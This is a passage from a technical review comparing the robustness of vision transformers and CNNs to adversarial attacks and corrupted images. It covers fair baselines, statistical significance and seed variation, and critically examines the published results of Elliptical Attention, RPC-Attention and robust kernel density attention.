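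In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) aligned the training of 49 architectures and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained every model for 100 epochs with only simple augmentation (random crops, flips and color changes). They used the optimizer SGD for the CNNs and AdamW for the transformers, because SGD can make transformer training fail. The five best models under AutoAttack were all transformers, and the five best on ImageNet-C were all CNNs.

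### Why the rankings disagree

The aligned training recipe suited ResNet-50 better than ViT-B/16. ResNet-50 reached a clean accuracy of 76.3 percent, while ViT-B/16 reached 66.7 percent, compared with 75.1 percent under a recipe designed for ViTs. The table shows how training affected the ImageNet-C score in Tang and colleagues' experiments. The score is 100 minus the corruption error, so higher is better.

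| Training | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned recipe | 30.0 | 41.4 |
| Aligned recipe with AugMix augmentation | – | 44.3 |
| Aligned recipe with dropout | 40.5 | – |
| Recipe designed for ViTs | 41.5 | – |
| Aligned recipe with ImageNet-21K pre-training | 50.2 | 42.7 |

Under the aligned recipe, the CNN leads by 11 points. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, removes nearly all of that lead by itself. Pre-training both models on more images puts the ViT ahead by 7.5 points. So the ranking on corrupted images depends on the recipe and the data at least as much as on the architecture.

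Training also affects the attack results. The recipe designed for ViTs improved ViT-B/16's score on ImageNet-C but lowered its worst score over several attacks at 0.5/255 from 22.3 to 18.7. The plain recipe therefore made this ViT better under attack and worse under corruption, which moved it toward the ranking that Tang and colleagues reported.

Changing only the training method can shift robust accuracy at small budgets nearly as much as changing the family of network. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* tests two public versions of ViT-B/16, one pre-trained on ImageNet-21K and the other trained from scratch with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights around which the loss stays low. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001, the first kept 39.8 percent accuracy and the second kept 59.8 percent. This 20-point difference is nearly as large as the 27-point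 difference between the first version and ResNet50-32x4d.

In one of Bai and colleagues' experiments, data augmentation accounted for all of the transformer's apparent advantage. They attacked images with up to four textured patches, covering at most 10 percent of the image in total. DeiT-S, the transformer, kept 47.7 percent accuracy, and ResNet-50 kept only 19.7 percent. But DeiT-S had trained with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another, and ResNet-50 had not. ResNet-50 kept 49.1 percent when it trained with CutMix, and 52.4 percent when it also trained with a second kind of augmentation. Its accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

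Attack strength also changes which model ranks higher. Under 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.001, the transformer Swin-S scored 40.0 percent and ResNet50-32x4d scored 28.2, but under AutoAttack Swin-S fell behind, with 7.9 percent to ResNet's 13.2. PGD overestimated the robustness of Swin-S by 32 points and that of ViT-S/16 by only 7, so a weak attack doesn't lower all models' scores by a similar amount. Tang and colleagues found that ViTs beat ResNets under AutoAttack but not under FGSM. Under PGD, DeiTs beat ResNeXts (another family of CNNs) at a budget of 0.5/255 but lost to them at 2/255.

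The ranking also depends on the choice of noise. Swin-B came first on ImageNet-A, while CNNs took the top places on ImageNet-C, even though Tang and colleagues count both as natural noise. Networks within one family also differ widely. Two CNNs with almost the same parameter count and clean accuracy, WideResNet-101-2 and RepVGG-B3, scored 36.6 and 23.7 under PGD at 0.5/255. Comparing one ViT with one CNN therefore gives only weak evidence about the two families.

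### Closer matching since 2021

*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, which Bai also co-wrote, revised the earlier explanation of the transformer's advantage under shift. Its main experiments trained every model with the full 300-epoch DeiT recipe and kept computation roughly equal. The researchers gave ResNets three features of transformers other than attention: cutting the image into patches at the start, filters that cover a larger area, and fewer activation and normalization layers. The best resulting CNN had an ImageNet-C error of 40.9 percent, against 42.8 for DeiT-S, and an accuracy of 20.2 percent on Stylized-ImageNet, against 16.2. Its clean accuracy was slightly lower than that of DeiT-S, so general accuracy does not explain the lead. A network evidently does not need attention to reach this level of robustness. Attention could still contribute to the robustness of DeiT-S,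 since two designs can reach the same score in different ways.

Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, object to any comparison that trains CNNs and transformers with the same recipe. They argue that shortening DeiT's training to match a CNN's makes DeiT worse than anyone would accept in practice. They compared each model under its own training recipe, with ImageNet-21K pre-training for all. ConvNeXt-B, a CNN that borrows much of its design from transformers, beat Swin-B, which is the same size, on all four shifted test sets. Among the larger versions, Swin-L won on ImageNet-A (59.5 against 58.2 percent) and ConvNeXt-L won narrowly on the other three. Swin-B also scored much closer to ConvNeXt-B than to ViT-B/16, a transformer of the same size. On ImageNet-A, Swin-B scored 49.7 percent, ConvNeXt-B 52.6 percent and ViT-B/16 24.2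 percent.

Pinto and colleagues also tested the idea that attention makes a model use more of the evidence in an image because it covers the whole image. They joined a handwritten digit to a photograph so that either half was enough to predict the label, and fine-tuned the models on these pairs. ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B both stayed above 99 percent accuracy when the photograph was replaced with a random one, but dropped to about 48 percent, no better than guessing between the two classes, when the digit was replaced instead. Both models had learned to rely on the digit, which was the easier half, and ignore the photograph.

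The largest of these comparisons, *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), covers 326 models. It compares transformers with CNNs designed in 2020 or later, pairing models whose parameter counts differ by less than a million. Average clean accuracy was 81 percent in both groups. Transformers kept 69 percent of that accuracy on corrupted images and 62 percent on shifted ones, while CNNs kept 62 and 54 percent. Both differences were statistically significant. Under FGSM and PGD, transformers kept 20 percent and CNNs 11 percent, but the difference was not significant because individual models varied so much. Hesse and colleagues advise caution because they could control fewer variables here than in their other experiments.

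In the same study, a 600-epoch training recipe called A1 raised the share of accuracy kept under attack from 12 to 47 percent with the architectures unchanged. That 35-point rise is nearly four times the difference between transformers and CNNs. Hesse and colleagues suggest that longer training moves decision boundaries farther from the images. Gradient masking could also explain the rise, because the score comes from FGSM and PGD and these models had no adversarial training. However, the paper reports that AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions overall. With A1, the share of accuracy kept on corrupted images fell from 50 to 6 percent, a drop large enough to justify checking how the images were preprocessed.

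Together, the matched studies give little reason to think that attention protects against adversarial attacks at standard perturbation budgets. Transformers often do better than CNNs on corrupted and shifted images, but a CNN that shares their other design features can do as well.

### Building a matched baseline

Comparing a model with and without a module is easier than comparing transformers with convolutional networks, because most of the network stays the same and one training recipe can reasonably suit both versions. The baseline still has to match the tested model in everything else that affects robustness, including some things that papers seldom list.

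A module usually adds parameters and computation, and a plain model of the same total size might gain as much robustness. Models with equal parameter counts can still differ in computation. ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16 both have about 305 million parameters, but according to Pinto and colleagues they use about 15 and 61 billion operations per image, respectively, because smaller patches produce more tokens. A good test therefore includes two baselines, the original model and a wider or deeper version that matches the parameter count and computation of the model with the module.

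The data, augmentation and schedule must also match. When Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S for 300 epochs with its full recipe, its ImageNet-C error fell from 48.0 to 42.8 percent, a larger improvement than many modules achieve. A baseline figure copied from another paper may come from a shorter schedule, and benchmark tables can put unmatched models in neighboring rows. In *EasyRobust*, for example, the basic settings are 90 epochs with crops and flips for CNNs, and 300 epochs with much stronger augmentation for ViTs. If a researcher inserts a module into a trained model and fine-tunes it, the baseline needs the same fine-tuning.

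How test images are prepared can change which model scores higher. Pinto and colleagues normally resized every image to 256 pixels and cropped the central 224. When they switched to the settings that a model library recommends for each network, the CNN BiT-R50x1's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 11.0 to 26.9 percent without retraining, while ViT-B/16's fell from 24.2 to 23.3 percent. The CNN went from 13.2 points behind to 3.6 points ahead.

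Tuning effort is harder to equalize. A researcher may try many learning rates and positions for a new module but run the baseline once with default settings. A fair comparison gives each version the same number of trials and chooses its best settings using images outside the test set. Bai and colleagues chose ResNet-50's best recipe by its scores on the test benchmarks. This favored the CNN, so the gap they still found is more convincing. Choosing a new module's settings this way would exaggerate its benefit.

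### Removing, replacing and varying the module

If the matched baseline performs worse, the module or something that comes with it helped. Many modules have several parts, such as a new attention formula, an extra normalization layer and a different way of setting the initial weights. Retraining the model with each part removed in turn shows which ones matter. Switching a part off in a trained model is a weaker test because the other layers have adapted to it. Accuracy can fall sharply even if a model trained without that part would have done equally well.

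A placebo module has the same size and uses the same compute as the real one but lacks the feature that supposedly provides robustness. For a module that hides suspicious tokens, the placebo could hide the same number of tokens at random. For a layer that smooths features, it could be a layer of the same size that is free to learn any weights. If the placebo helps as much as the module, the module does improve robustness, but not for the proposed reason.

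The redesigned ResNets allow a test close to this. In four CNN designs, the researchers replaced the first stage with either 16-pixel patches or a short stack of ordinary convolutions that needs about the same compute. The table shows averages over the four designs.

| First stage | Clean accuracy | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.8 | 11.6 | 48.7 |
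| Stack of convolutions | 79.5 | 16.5 | 48.0 |
| 16-pixel patches | 78.1 | 16.9 | 43.7 |

The stack of convolutions in the middle row produces almost the same gain on Stylized-ImageNet as patches do, so that gain cannot depend on patches. The gain on ImageNet-C does seem to depend on them. Without the middle row, patches would seem to improve both kinds of robustness. The stack's inventors designed it to make training easier, so it is not a pure placebo, but it still separates the two effects.

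A dose test varies the strength of the supposed cause. If larger patches make a network more tolerant of corruption, the error should fall steadily as patches grow. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* reports average ImageNet-C errors of 49.4 percent with 4-pixel patches, 46.4 with 8-pixel patches and about 44 with 16-pixel patches. The smallest patches did slightly worse than the original first stage, so patches help only if they are large enough. However, the researchers kept the computation constant by adding layers later in the network as the patches grew, so depth increased along with patch size and could explain some of the improvement. For an attention module, the dose could be how many layers contain it or how many iterations it runs.

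### How precisely the test images measure a gain

Once the comparison is fair, chance is the next concern. If a model labels a proportion p of n randomly chosen images correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

At 25 percent robust accuracy, the standard error is 0.19 percentage points with 50,000 images and 1.37 points with 1,000. The 95 percent margin of error is about twice that, or 0.4 and 2.7 points. When two models are tested on separate sets of 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference between them is about 1.9 points, so a gain of 2 or 3 points could easily be due to chance.

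Testing both models on the same images is more precise, because an image that both get right, or both get wrong, tells us nothing about which is better. Only the disagreements count. Let b be the number of images that only the modified model gets right, and c the number that only the baseline gets right. The gain is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n.

If the baseline classifies 250 of 1,000 attacked images correctly and the modified model classifies 275 correctly, the gain is 2.5 percentage points. How reliable that gain is depends on how much the two models' errors overlap.

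| Errors of the two models | Both right | Only baseline right | Only modified model right | Both wrong | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same | 230 | 20 | 45 | 705 | 0.80 points |
| Mostly different | 115 | 135 | 160 | 590 | 1.72 points |

McNemar's test turns these counts into a probability. If the module made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either model. A split at least as uneven as 45 to 20 would occur about 0.3 percent of the time, and one at least as uneven as 160 to 135 about 16 percent. Only the first result is good evidence that the modified model is better, although both papers would report the same 25.0 and 27.5 percent. Readers can't calculate b and c from those two figures, so authors should publish them.

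Pairing also works for robust accuracy, because the original images are the same even though the attacker makes a different perturbation for each model. It is impossible when the baseline's figure comes from another paper that used a different subset of images.

### Why one training run is not enough

All of these calculations apply to two particular sets of trained weights. Training the same architecture again would change the random starting weights, the order of the images and the random augmentation, and therefore the accuracy. Testing on more images does not reduce this variation. Bai and colleagues used all 50,000 validation images to measure their 4.3-point gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 at a budget of 0.001. Even without pairing, the gap's standard error is only 0.25 points, so those two trained networks certainly differ. But with only one trained network of each kind, the result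 cannot show how often the gap would reappear with new random seeds.

To measure the variation, researchers have to train each version several times. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* reports results from three seeds for each of its four redesigned CNNs. The standard deviation between runs was 0.1 to 0.2 points for clean accuracy but 0.2 to 0.6 points for ImageNet-C error, so stable clean accuracy does not imply stable robustness. The paper reports only one run for each baseline. That hardly affects its main result, since one design lowered the error from 50.1 to an average of 41.7 percent, but it would matter a great deal when testing a module that gains half a point.

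If σ is the standard deviation between runs, s the standard error from sampling images, and k the number of runs of each version, the standard error of the average gain is approximately

√( 2σ²/k + s² ).

With σ = 0.6 and enough images to make s negligible, this is 0.85 points for one run of each version and 0.49 for three. Three runs give only a rough estimate of σ. If results are normally distributed across runs, the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. An ordinary t-test accounts for this uncertainty and would require a gain of about 1.4 points with three runs of each version, or 0.9 points with five.

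A table that gives an average and a standard deviation should state what the researchers repeated. Repeating an attack on the same weights measures only the randomness of the attack. Training the models with and without the module from the same seed doesn't remove the randomness of training, because adding a module changes the network's starting weights and the course of training.

Variation between runs also makes unequal tuning misleading. Suppose a module has no effect, σ is 0.6, and a researcher tries ten settings of it, training the model once with each. The best of the ten runs will beat the true average by about 0.9 points through luck, an advantage that a baseline trained once doesn't have. To avoid this, the researcher can choose the setting on separate validation images, retrain the model with new seeds, and report only the new runs.

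## Attention layers derived from robust statistics, and what their reported numbers show

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data are bad. One extreme value can shift an average by any amount, for example, but barely moves the median. Self-attention is a weighted average over tokens, so several groups have tried to replace it with a more robust estimate. Three of the resulting layers are robust kernel density attention (2022), Elliptical Attention (2024) and RPC-Attention (2024). The papers report tests mainly in ViTs with 5 to 6 million parameters, trained on ImageNet, with higher accuracy under attack than ordinary attention. They share some attack settings, so the results in one help to check those in another.

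### Attention as regression over the tokens

Robust kernel density attention and Elliptical Attention both start from an analogy with regression. Suppose each value vector is a noisy observation of an unknown function f of its key, vⱼ = f(kⱼ) + noise, and a query q is a new point at which the layer needs to estimate f. The Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a standard method from statistics, averages the observed values and gives more weight to those with nearby keys:

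f̂(q) = Σⱼ vⱼ G(q, kⱼ) / Σⱼ G(q, kⱼ), with G(q, k) = exp( −‖q − k‖² / 2σ² ).

The squared distance expands to ‖q‖² + ‖kⱼ‖² − 2 q·kⱼ. The factor from ‖q‖² is the same for every key, so it cancels. If all keys have the same length, the factor from ‖kⱼ‖² cancels too. With σ² = √D, the remaining expression is exactly the softmax attention formula.

Standard ViTs don't force their keys to have equal lengths. *Elliptical Attention* treats the leftover factor as a constant of proportionality, but this factor varies from key to key and gives longer keys extra weight. In the three-token example from the first section, A = (1, 0) attends to A, B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1) with weights 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40, while the kernel regression weights are 0.46, 0.22 and 0.32. Attention gives C more weight than regression does because C is longer. Theorems about kernel regression therefore apply only approximately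 to an ordinary ViT. Robust kernel density attention avoids this problem by normalizing the keys.

### Giving unusual keys less weight

The denominator of the estimator, divided by the number of tokens, measures how densely the keys cluster around the query. This is a kernel density estimate, and *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation* makes it less sensitive to outliers. Let φ(k) stand for the bump-shaped function G(k, ·) centered on a key. The ordinary estimate is the average of these bumps, which is the function p that minimizes the sum of the squared distances ‖φ(kⱼ) − p‖². Squaring gives unusual keys a large influence. The robust version replaces the square with a function that grows more slowly, such as the Huber loss, which is quadratic up to a threshold a and linear beyond it. The solution is a weighted average of the bumps, with weights proportional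 to

1 if dⱼ ≤ a, and a/dⱼ if dⱼ > a, where dⱼ = ‖φ(kⱼ) − p‖.

The weights depend on p and p depends on the weights, so the full method alternates between them. To save time, the layer makes a single update. Its output for query i is

hᵢ = Σⱼ ωⱼ vⱼ G(qᵢ, kⱼ) / Σⱼ ω′ⱼ G(qᵢ, kⱼ),

where the weights ω come from the keys and values together, and ω′ from the keys alone. The coefficients on the values therefore need not add up to one, as they do in ordinary attention.

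For example, suppose two keys nearly coincide (G = 0.9) and a third is far from both (G close to 0). If all three start with equal weights, their distances from p are 0.52, 0.52 and 0.93. With a threshold of 0.5, one update changes the weights from 0.33 each to 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22, so the outlier loses about a third of its weight. Moving the outlier farther away would change little, because dⱼ cannot exceed √2 with this kernel.

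A second version, SPKDE, finds its weights by solving an optimization problem in every layer, and the timings in *Elliptical Attention* put it at about half the speed of an ordinary ViT. The median-of-means version is much faster. It draws several random subsets of the tokens, computes the average of G(qᵢ, kⱼ) in each, and applies attention only within the subset I that has the median average:

hᵢ = Σ over j in I of vⱼ G(qᵢ, kⱼ) / Σ over j in I of G(qᵢ, kⱼ).

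The classical median-of-means method uses blocks that don't overlap, so one bad data point can spoil only one block, and taking the median limits that block's effect. The subsets in this layer overlap, so the classical guarantee does not apply here. In the paper's language experiments, each subset was 80 percent as long as the full sequence, so any given bad token would land in more than half of the subsets on average. The subsets are also random, so a white-box attack should average its gradients over many draws.

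Both versions assume that only a minority of the data are bad. An attacker with a per-pixel budget can change all 196 patches slightly, and none of the resulting keys has to be an outlier. An adversarial patch fits the assumption better. In the patch attack described earlier, one altered key moves toward the queries and away from the other keys, so robust weights could reduce its influence. However, the three papers report attacks that alter the whole image. Down-weighting can also remove useful evidence. If a small bird sits against a plain sky, the bird's patches produce the unusual keys.

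The table shows accuracy on ImageNet with a stated budget of 1/255, a quarter of the usual one.

| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA (query-only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 72.23 | 52.61 | 41.84 | 48.34 |
| With Huber weights | 72.83 | 55.83 | 44.15 | 52.42 |
| With SPKDE | 73.22 | 56.03 | 44.51 | 52.64 |
| With median-of-means | 71.94 | 55.76 | 43.78 | 49.38 |

SPKDE raises accuracy under PGD by 2.7 points and the retention ratio from 57.9 to 60.8 percent, so its higher clean accuracy does not explain the whole gain. But *Elliptical Attention* lists a DeiT with exactly the same clean, FGSM, PGD and SPSA figures as this ViT, and reports that APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, reduces its accuracy to 27.75 percent at the same budget and with the cross-entropy loss. PGD therefore overestimated the baseline's robustness by at least 14 points, five times the gain from SPKDE. The gain might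 persist under a stronger attack, but these figures are not enough to tell.

The step size may explain the weak attack. All three papers describe PGD with 20 steps of size 0.15. If that number is on the same scale as the budget of 1/255, each step is about 38 times the budget. The projection then returns every pixel with a nonzero gradient to the edge of its permitted range, so the attack cannot try values in between.

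The gains under distribution shift also depend on an unusually low baseline. In the robust kernel density paper, the ordinary ViT scores only 3.1 percent on ImageNet-R, and the version with Huber weights scores 35.7 percent. *Elliptical Attention* and the RPC-Attention paper report 32.2 and 32.4 percent for ordinary ViTs with almost the same clean accuracy. Measured against those baselines, the gain would be a little over 3 points instead of about 33.

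### Stretching the distance between queries and keys

The kernel in the regression formula treats all directions alike. If f hardly changes along one coordinate, an estimator can safely average over keys that are far away in that direction. It then uses more observations, which reduces the effect of noise without blurring the real variation in f. *Elliptical Attention* applies this idea by giving each of the D coordinates its own weight, so that the region of nearby keys becomes an ellipsoid instead of a sphere. The layer computes

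softmax( Q M Kᵀ / √D ) V,

where M is a diagonal matrix with entries m₁, …, m_D. Setting every entry to 1 gives ordinary attention.

If M = diag(1, 0.25), the second coordinate counts a quarter as much as the first. In the three-token example, this changes C's attention weights on A, B and C from 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 to 0.36, 0.21 and 0.43. B's weight falls because B matches C only in the second coordinate.

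The entries of M should be large for coordinates along which f changes quickly. Measuring that directly would require two extra attention passes per coordinate, so the layer uses a cheap substitute. It compares the value vectors in the current layer with those in the previous one and averages the change in each coordinate over the tokens:

mᵢ = average over tokens of | vᵢ(this layer) − vᵢ(previous layer) | / δ.

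It then divides all the entries by the largest, so none exceeds 1. The estimate adds no learned parameters, but the layer cannot be the first in the network.

The proof that mᵢ ranks the coordinates correctly relies on the strong assumption that the i-th coordinate of f depends only on the i-th coordinate of the key. In a ViT, separate learned matrices produce the keys and the values, and nothing in the architecture links the i-th entry of a key to the i-th entry of a value. Training might create such a link, because the network learns with M in place, but the proof assumes the link already exists.

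### A smaller bound does not mean a less sensitive layer

*Elliptical Attention* supports its claim of robustness with a theorem, Proposition 1. If noise ε changes a query from q to q + ε, the layer's output h satisfies

‖h(q) − h(q + ε)‖ ≤ ( Σⱼ ‖vⱼ‖ √( Σᵢ κᵢⱼ² mᵢ² ) ) ‖ε‖.

Here κᵢⱼ is a quarter of the absolute value of key j's i-th entry, plus the absolute values of all the other keys' i-th entries. Ordinary attention has every mᵢ = 1, while Elliptical Attention has mᵢ ≤ 1, so its bound is smaller for the same keys and values. A smaller upper bound does not imply a smaller error, so the paper's conclusion that the achievable error is also lower does not follow.

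The bound is also very loose. For ordinary attention in the three-token example, the formula, with the division by √D included, gives a bound of 5.1 on how far the output can move relative to the query. The true maximum over all queries is 0.35. The gap widens with more tokens. If keys and values keep the same typical size, the bound grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens, but the output is always a weighted average of the values, so it can never move farther than the greatest distance between two of them.

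Lowering the bound can make the layer more sensitive. In the earlier example of a saturated softmax, two tokens' scores differ by 10 and the slope of the first token's weight is 0.000045. Halving every entry of M halves the bound, but it also reduces the score gap to 5, where the slope is 0.0066. A change in the query now changes the gap half as much as before, so the sensitivity is 0.0033, about 73 times what it was. This example doesn't show what happens in a trained model, but it does show that a lower bound alone doesn't imply lower sensitivity.

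Training further complicates the comparison because a model can learn keys that offset M. If every mᵢ were 0.5, for example, doubling every key vector would restore the original attention weights and the original bound. A fair comparison would therefore need the keys and values that each model learns. The proposition also treats M as fixed, although the layer computes it from value vectors that an attacker can influence. An extension of the proof covers noise in the keys and values but still holds M constant. The result also covers only one attention layer, whereas a bound for a whole model must include everything after that layer.

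### Elliptical Attention under AutoAttack

The published AutoAttack results give better evidence than the theorem. The table shows accuracy at a budget of 1/255 for the baseline DeiT, for Elliptical Attention, and for a version that replaces the estimate of M with random numbers.

| Attack | DeiT | Random M | Elliptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.23 | 71.44 | 72.36 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 27.75 | 27.85 | 31.27 |
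| APGD, targeted | 27.74 | 28.60 | 29.69 |
| FAB (boundary attack) | 71.61 | 68.54 | 71.74 |
| Square (query-only) | 43.55 | 47.24 | 47.25 |
| All four | 26.08 | 26.33 | 27.45 |

Elliptical Attention improves accuracy by 3.5 points under the first attack, but by only 1.4 when an image must be classified correctly under all four. The combined figure matters more because an attacker can choose whichever method works. Clean accuracy is almost unchanged, so the remaining gain comes from better retention, which rises from 36.1 to 37.9 percent. The paper also reports a 2.3-point rise in average accuracy over the four attacks, but this average has no clear meaning for security, because a failed attack raises it as much as a real defense would.

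One of the attacks, FAB, failed. It should come close to APGD on an undefended model, but it reduced DeiT's accuracy by only 0.6 points. On FAN, another ViT variant, accuracy under FAB was 76.35 percent, higher than the clean accuracy of 76.31 percent, which is impossible in a correct evaluation. The other attacks largely make up for FAB's failure in the combined result, but the error suggests a problem in the setup that could affect them too.

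The random version works as a placebo, and it matches Elliptical Attention almost exactly under Square, so the gain against this query-only attack doesn't depend on estimating which coordinates matter. Under all four attacks, the random version beats DeiT by only 0.25 points, so the estimate may account for about one point. However, the paper describes the placebo as a random defense, which suggests that M changes between runs, and such randomness can disrupt an attack by itself. Drawing M once and keeping it fixed would give a cleaner control. In the same experiment on language modeling, the random version surprisingly predicted text better than Elliptical Attention when random words were replaced with a meaningless token, although it did worse on clean text.

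The published pseudocode computes M with gradients switched off, so an attack run on this code accounts for the image's effect on the queries, keys and values, but not on M. If the tested model used the same code, the white-box figures could be too high.

The largest gain in the paper is under SPSA, where DeiT's accuracy was 48.34 percent and Elliptical Attention's was 56.55 percent. The results table gives the SPSA budget as 1/255, but the experimental details give 0.1, or about 25/255. If the larger budget is correct, SPSA was a very poor attack, because APGD cut DeiT's accuracy to 27.75 percent with perturbations within 1/255, which a budget of 0.1 also allows. In a ViT-small, with a budget of 3/255 for the gradient attacks, Elliptical Attention gained 6.3 points under SPSA but only 1.0 under PGD and 0.3 under FGSM.

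Other comparisons in the paper also have problems. Its figures for robust kernel density attention, 52.25 percent under FGSM and 41.38 percent under PGD, are well below those in the paper that introduced the method. Five of the eight numbers in that row match the original paper's row for a different model, which combines median-of-means with the FourierFormer attention layer. By the original figures, Elliptical Attention is less accurate under FGSM (54.64 percent) than all four robust ViTs (55.76 to 56.03 percent). Under PGD it is more accurate than the best of them by less than half a percentage point.

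The results under distribution shift appear to mix two versions of the layer. The main comparison lists the ImageNet-A score of 7.63 percent mentioned earlier, along with 32.66 percent on ImageNet-R, where DeiT scores 32.22. In the paper's comparison of variants, 7.63 and 32.66 are the scores of a version that divides M by its average entry instead of its largest. The version described in the text scores 6.76 on ImageNet-A and 31.37 on ImageNet-R, both below DeiT's scores in the main comparison. Dividing by the average allows entries above 1, so Proposition 1 no longer guarantees a smaller bound for that variant. On ImageNet-C, Elliptical Attention does worse than DeiT in the main comparison, with an mCE of 73.59 against 72.21.

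### Separating the keys into a clean part and an error

RPC-Attention, from *Unveiling the Hidden Structure of Self-Attention via Kernel Principal Component Analysis*, is instead based on kernel principal component analysis. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which data vary most, and kernel PCA does the same after a nonlinear transformation. The paper argues that attention projects each query onto the principal directions of the keys. PCA is very sensitive to a few grossly wrong entries, so attention would share that weakness.

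Robust PCA deals with such entries by splitting the key matrix K into two parts. It solves

minimize ‖L‖* + λ ‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = K.

The first term is the sum of L's singular values, which is small when a few patterns explain most of the matrix. The second is the sum of the absolute entries of S, which favors a matrix that is mostly zeros. L should then contain the clean keys and S the isolated errors. RPC-Attention starts with S, L and Y at zero and repeats three steps:

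S ← shrink( K − L + Y/μ, λ/μ )

L ← attention( K − S − Y/μ )

Y ← Y + μ ( K − L − S ).

The shrink operation moves every entry toward zero by the threshold λ/μ and sets entries with a magnitude below the threshold to zero. A threshold of 2 turns 5, −1 and 0.5 into 3, 0 and 0. Y accumulates the remaining difference between K and L + S. RPC-Attention computes L with a pass of symmetric attention, in which the same vectors serve as queries and keys, whereas an exact algorithm would shrink singular values. It uses attention for this step because attention outputs tend to have few independent patterns. After a fixed number of iterations, the layer outputs L.

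The printed loop also differs from robust PCA in the sign of Y/μ. The terms in the paper's objective that link L to K are smallest at L = K − S + Y/μ, but the printed algorithm subtracts Y/μ. If the code does too, the correction from Y works in the wrong direction.

The threshold is also very high at the start. The paper sets 1/μ to four times the average absolute entry of K and uses λ = 4 for models that use the loop only in their first layer. The first iteration therefore assigns an entry to S only if it is more than 16 times that average. For normally distributed entries, that is nearly 13 standard deviations from the mean. Unless the keys contain such extreme values, S stays at zero and the first pass is ordinary symmetric attention. According to the printed formulas, a second pass with S still at zero applies attention to the output of the first. Smaller entries can cross the threshold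 in later iterations, as Y accumulates.

### What RPC-Attention gains, and over which baseline

The table compares SymViT, a small ViT with symmetric attention, with a version that adds six iterations of the loop to its first layer. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Test | SymViT | With RPC-Attention | Retention, SymViT | Retention, RPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70.44 | 71.49 | – | – |
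| Added noise | 67.81 | 68.81 | 96.3% | 96.3% |
| ImageNet-C, average accuracy | 41.45 | 42.76 | 58.8% | 59.8% |
| SPSA | 47.94 | 48.75 | 68.1% | 68.2% |
| Square | 41.50 | 43.64 | 58.9% | 61.0% |
| FGSM | 23.38 | 27.22 | 33.2% | 38.1% |
| PGD | 4.98 | 5.20 | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 23.09 | 24.74 | 32.8% | 34.6% |

Higher clean accuracy explains the whole gain under added noise and nearly all of it under SPSA. Under AutoAttack, accuracy would have been 23.43 percent if the retention ratio had not changed. About 1.3 of the 1.65 points are therefore a gain in robustness at this small budget. The evaluation used all 50,000 validation images, so sampling error is too small to explain the gain. The paper reports no standard deviations across the five runs, so the uncertainty from training is unknown.

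The gains on corrupted images don't clearly match the theory. RPC-Attention raises accuracy by 3.7 points in fog, which covers the whole image, but by only 1.8 points under impulse noise, which replaces isolated pixels. An error that is sparse in the image need not be sparse in the keys, so these results don't refute the mechanism, but they don't support it either.

The rows of the table do not all use the same budget. PGD leaves SymViT with 4.98 percent accuracy, while AutoAttack leaves it with 23.09 percent. AutoAttack includes two improved versions of PGD and should be the stronger attack at an equal budget, so PGD must have had a larger one. According to the paper, the PGD and FGSM results use the maximum budget in a plot, but the text does not state its value.

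SymViT kept 47.94 percent accuracy under SPSA with a stated budget of 0.1. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 23.09 percent using perturbations within 1/255, which also fall within SPSA's larger budget. SPSA therefore overestimated the model's accuracy under attack by at least 24 points.

The paper uses SPSA and Square to argue that the layer's robustness "is not due to any form of gradient masking". SPSA misses too many known perturbations to support that claim. Square is better evidence because it is weaker than the full AutoAttack on SymViT, as expected when gradients are useful, and RPC-Attention improves retention under it by two points. But a gain under a query-only attack does not rule out that masking also inflates retention under gradient attacks. The paper's appendix makes the more defensible claim that masking is not the only cause of the robustness.

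Another version of RPC-Attention, which runs two iterations in every layer, has a clean accuracy of 70.59 percent, almost the same as the baseline's. It gains 5.8 points under FGSM and 3.1 under SPSA, the largest gains of any version, but only 0.4 under AutoAttack. Most of its apparent robustness is therefore specific to the weaker attacks. Partial masking would produce this pattern, although the attacks' different budgets could also contribute. The same doubt applies to the FAN model, where RPC-Attention raised accuracy under PGD from 2.92 to 6.25 percent with almost no change in clean accuracy. The paper gives no AutoAttack result for that model.

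The choice of baseline matters even more. Symmetric attention makes a ViT less accurate, and RPC-Attention recovers only part of the loss. An ordinary ViT in the same paper, with separate queries and keys, has higher clean accuracy (72.11 percent) than any of the small symmetric models with RPC-Attention, and higher ImageNet-R accuracy (32.41 percent against at most 30.28). When the researchers added the loop to the first layer of this ordinary ViT, clean accuracy rose by only 0.23 points and ImageNet-A accuracy by 0.10. They attribute the small gains to the algorithm, which handles a single matrix and does not extend easily to separate queries and keys.

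The AutoAttack results support the same conclusion. The ordinary DeiT in *Elliptical Attention* kept 26.08 percent accuracy at 1/255, compared with 24.74 percent for SymViT with RPC-Attention. These figures come from different papers, so a gap this small could reflect differences in training or evaluation. Still, anyone choosing a model would want to know whether RPC-Attention is more robust than an ordinary ViT, and the published results give no reason to expect that it is.

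### Does attention perform kernel PCA?

The case for RPC-Attention also relies on the claim that attention performs kernel PCA. The derivation shows that attention outputs are projections onto principal directions if the value vectors have a particular form that depends on the keys. In a ViT, a learned matrix produces the values. *Unveiling the Hidden Structure of Self-Attention via Kernel Principal Component Analysis* presents measurements as evidence that training gives the values this form, but leaves a proof to future work.

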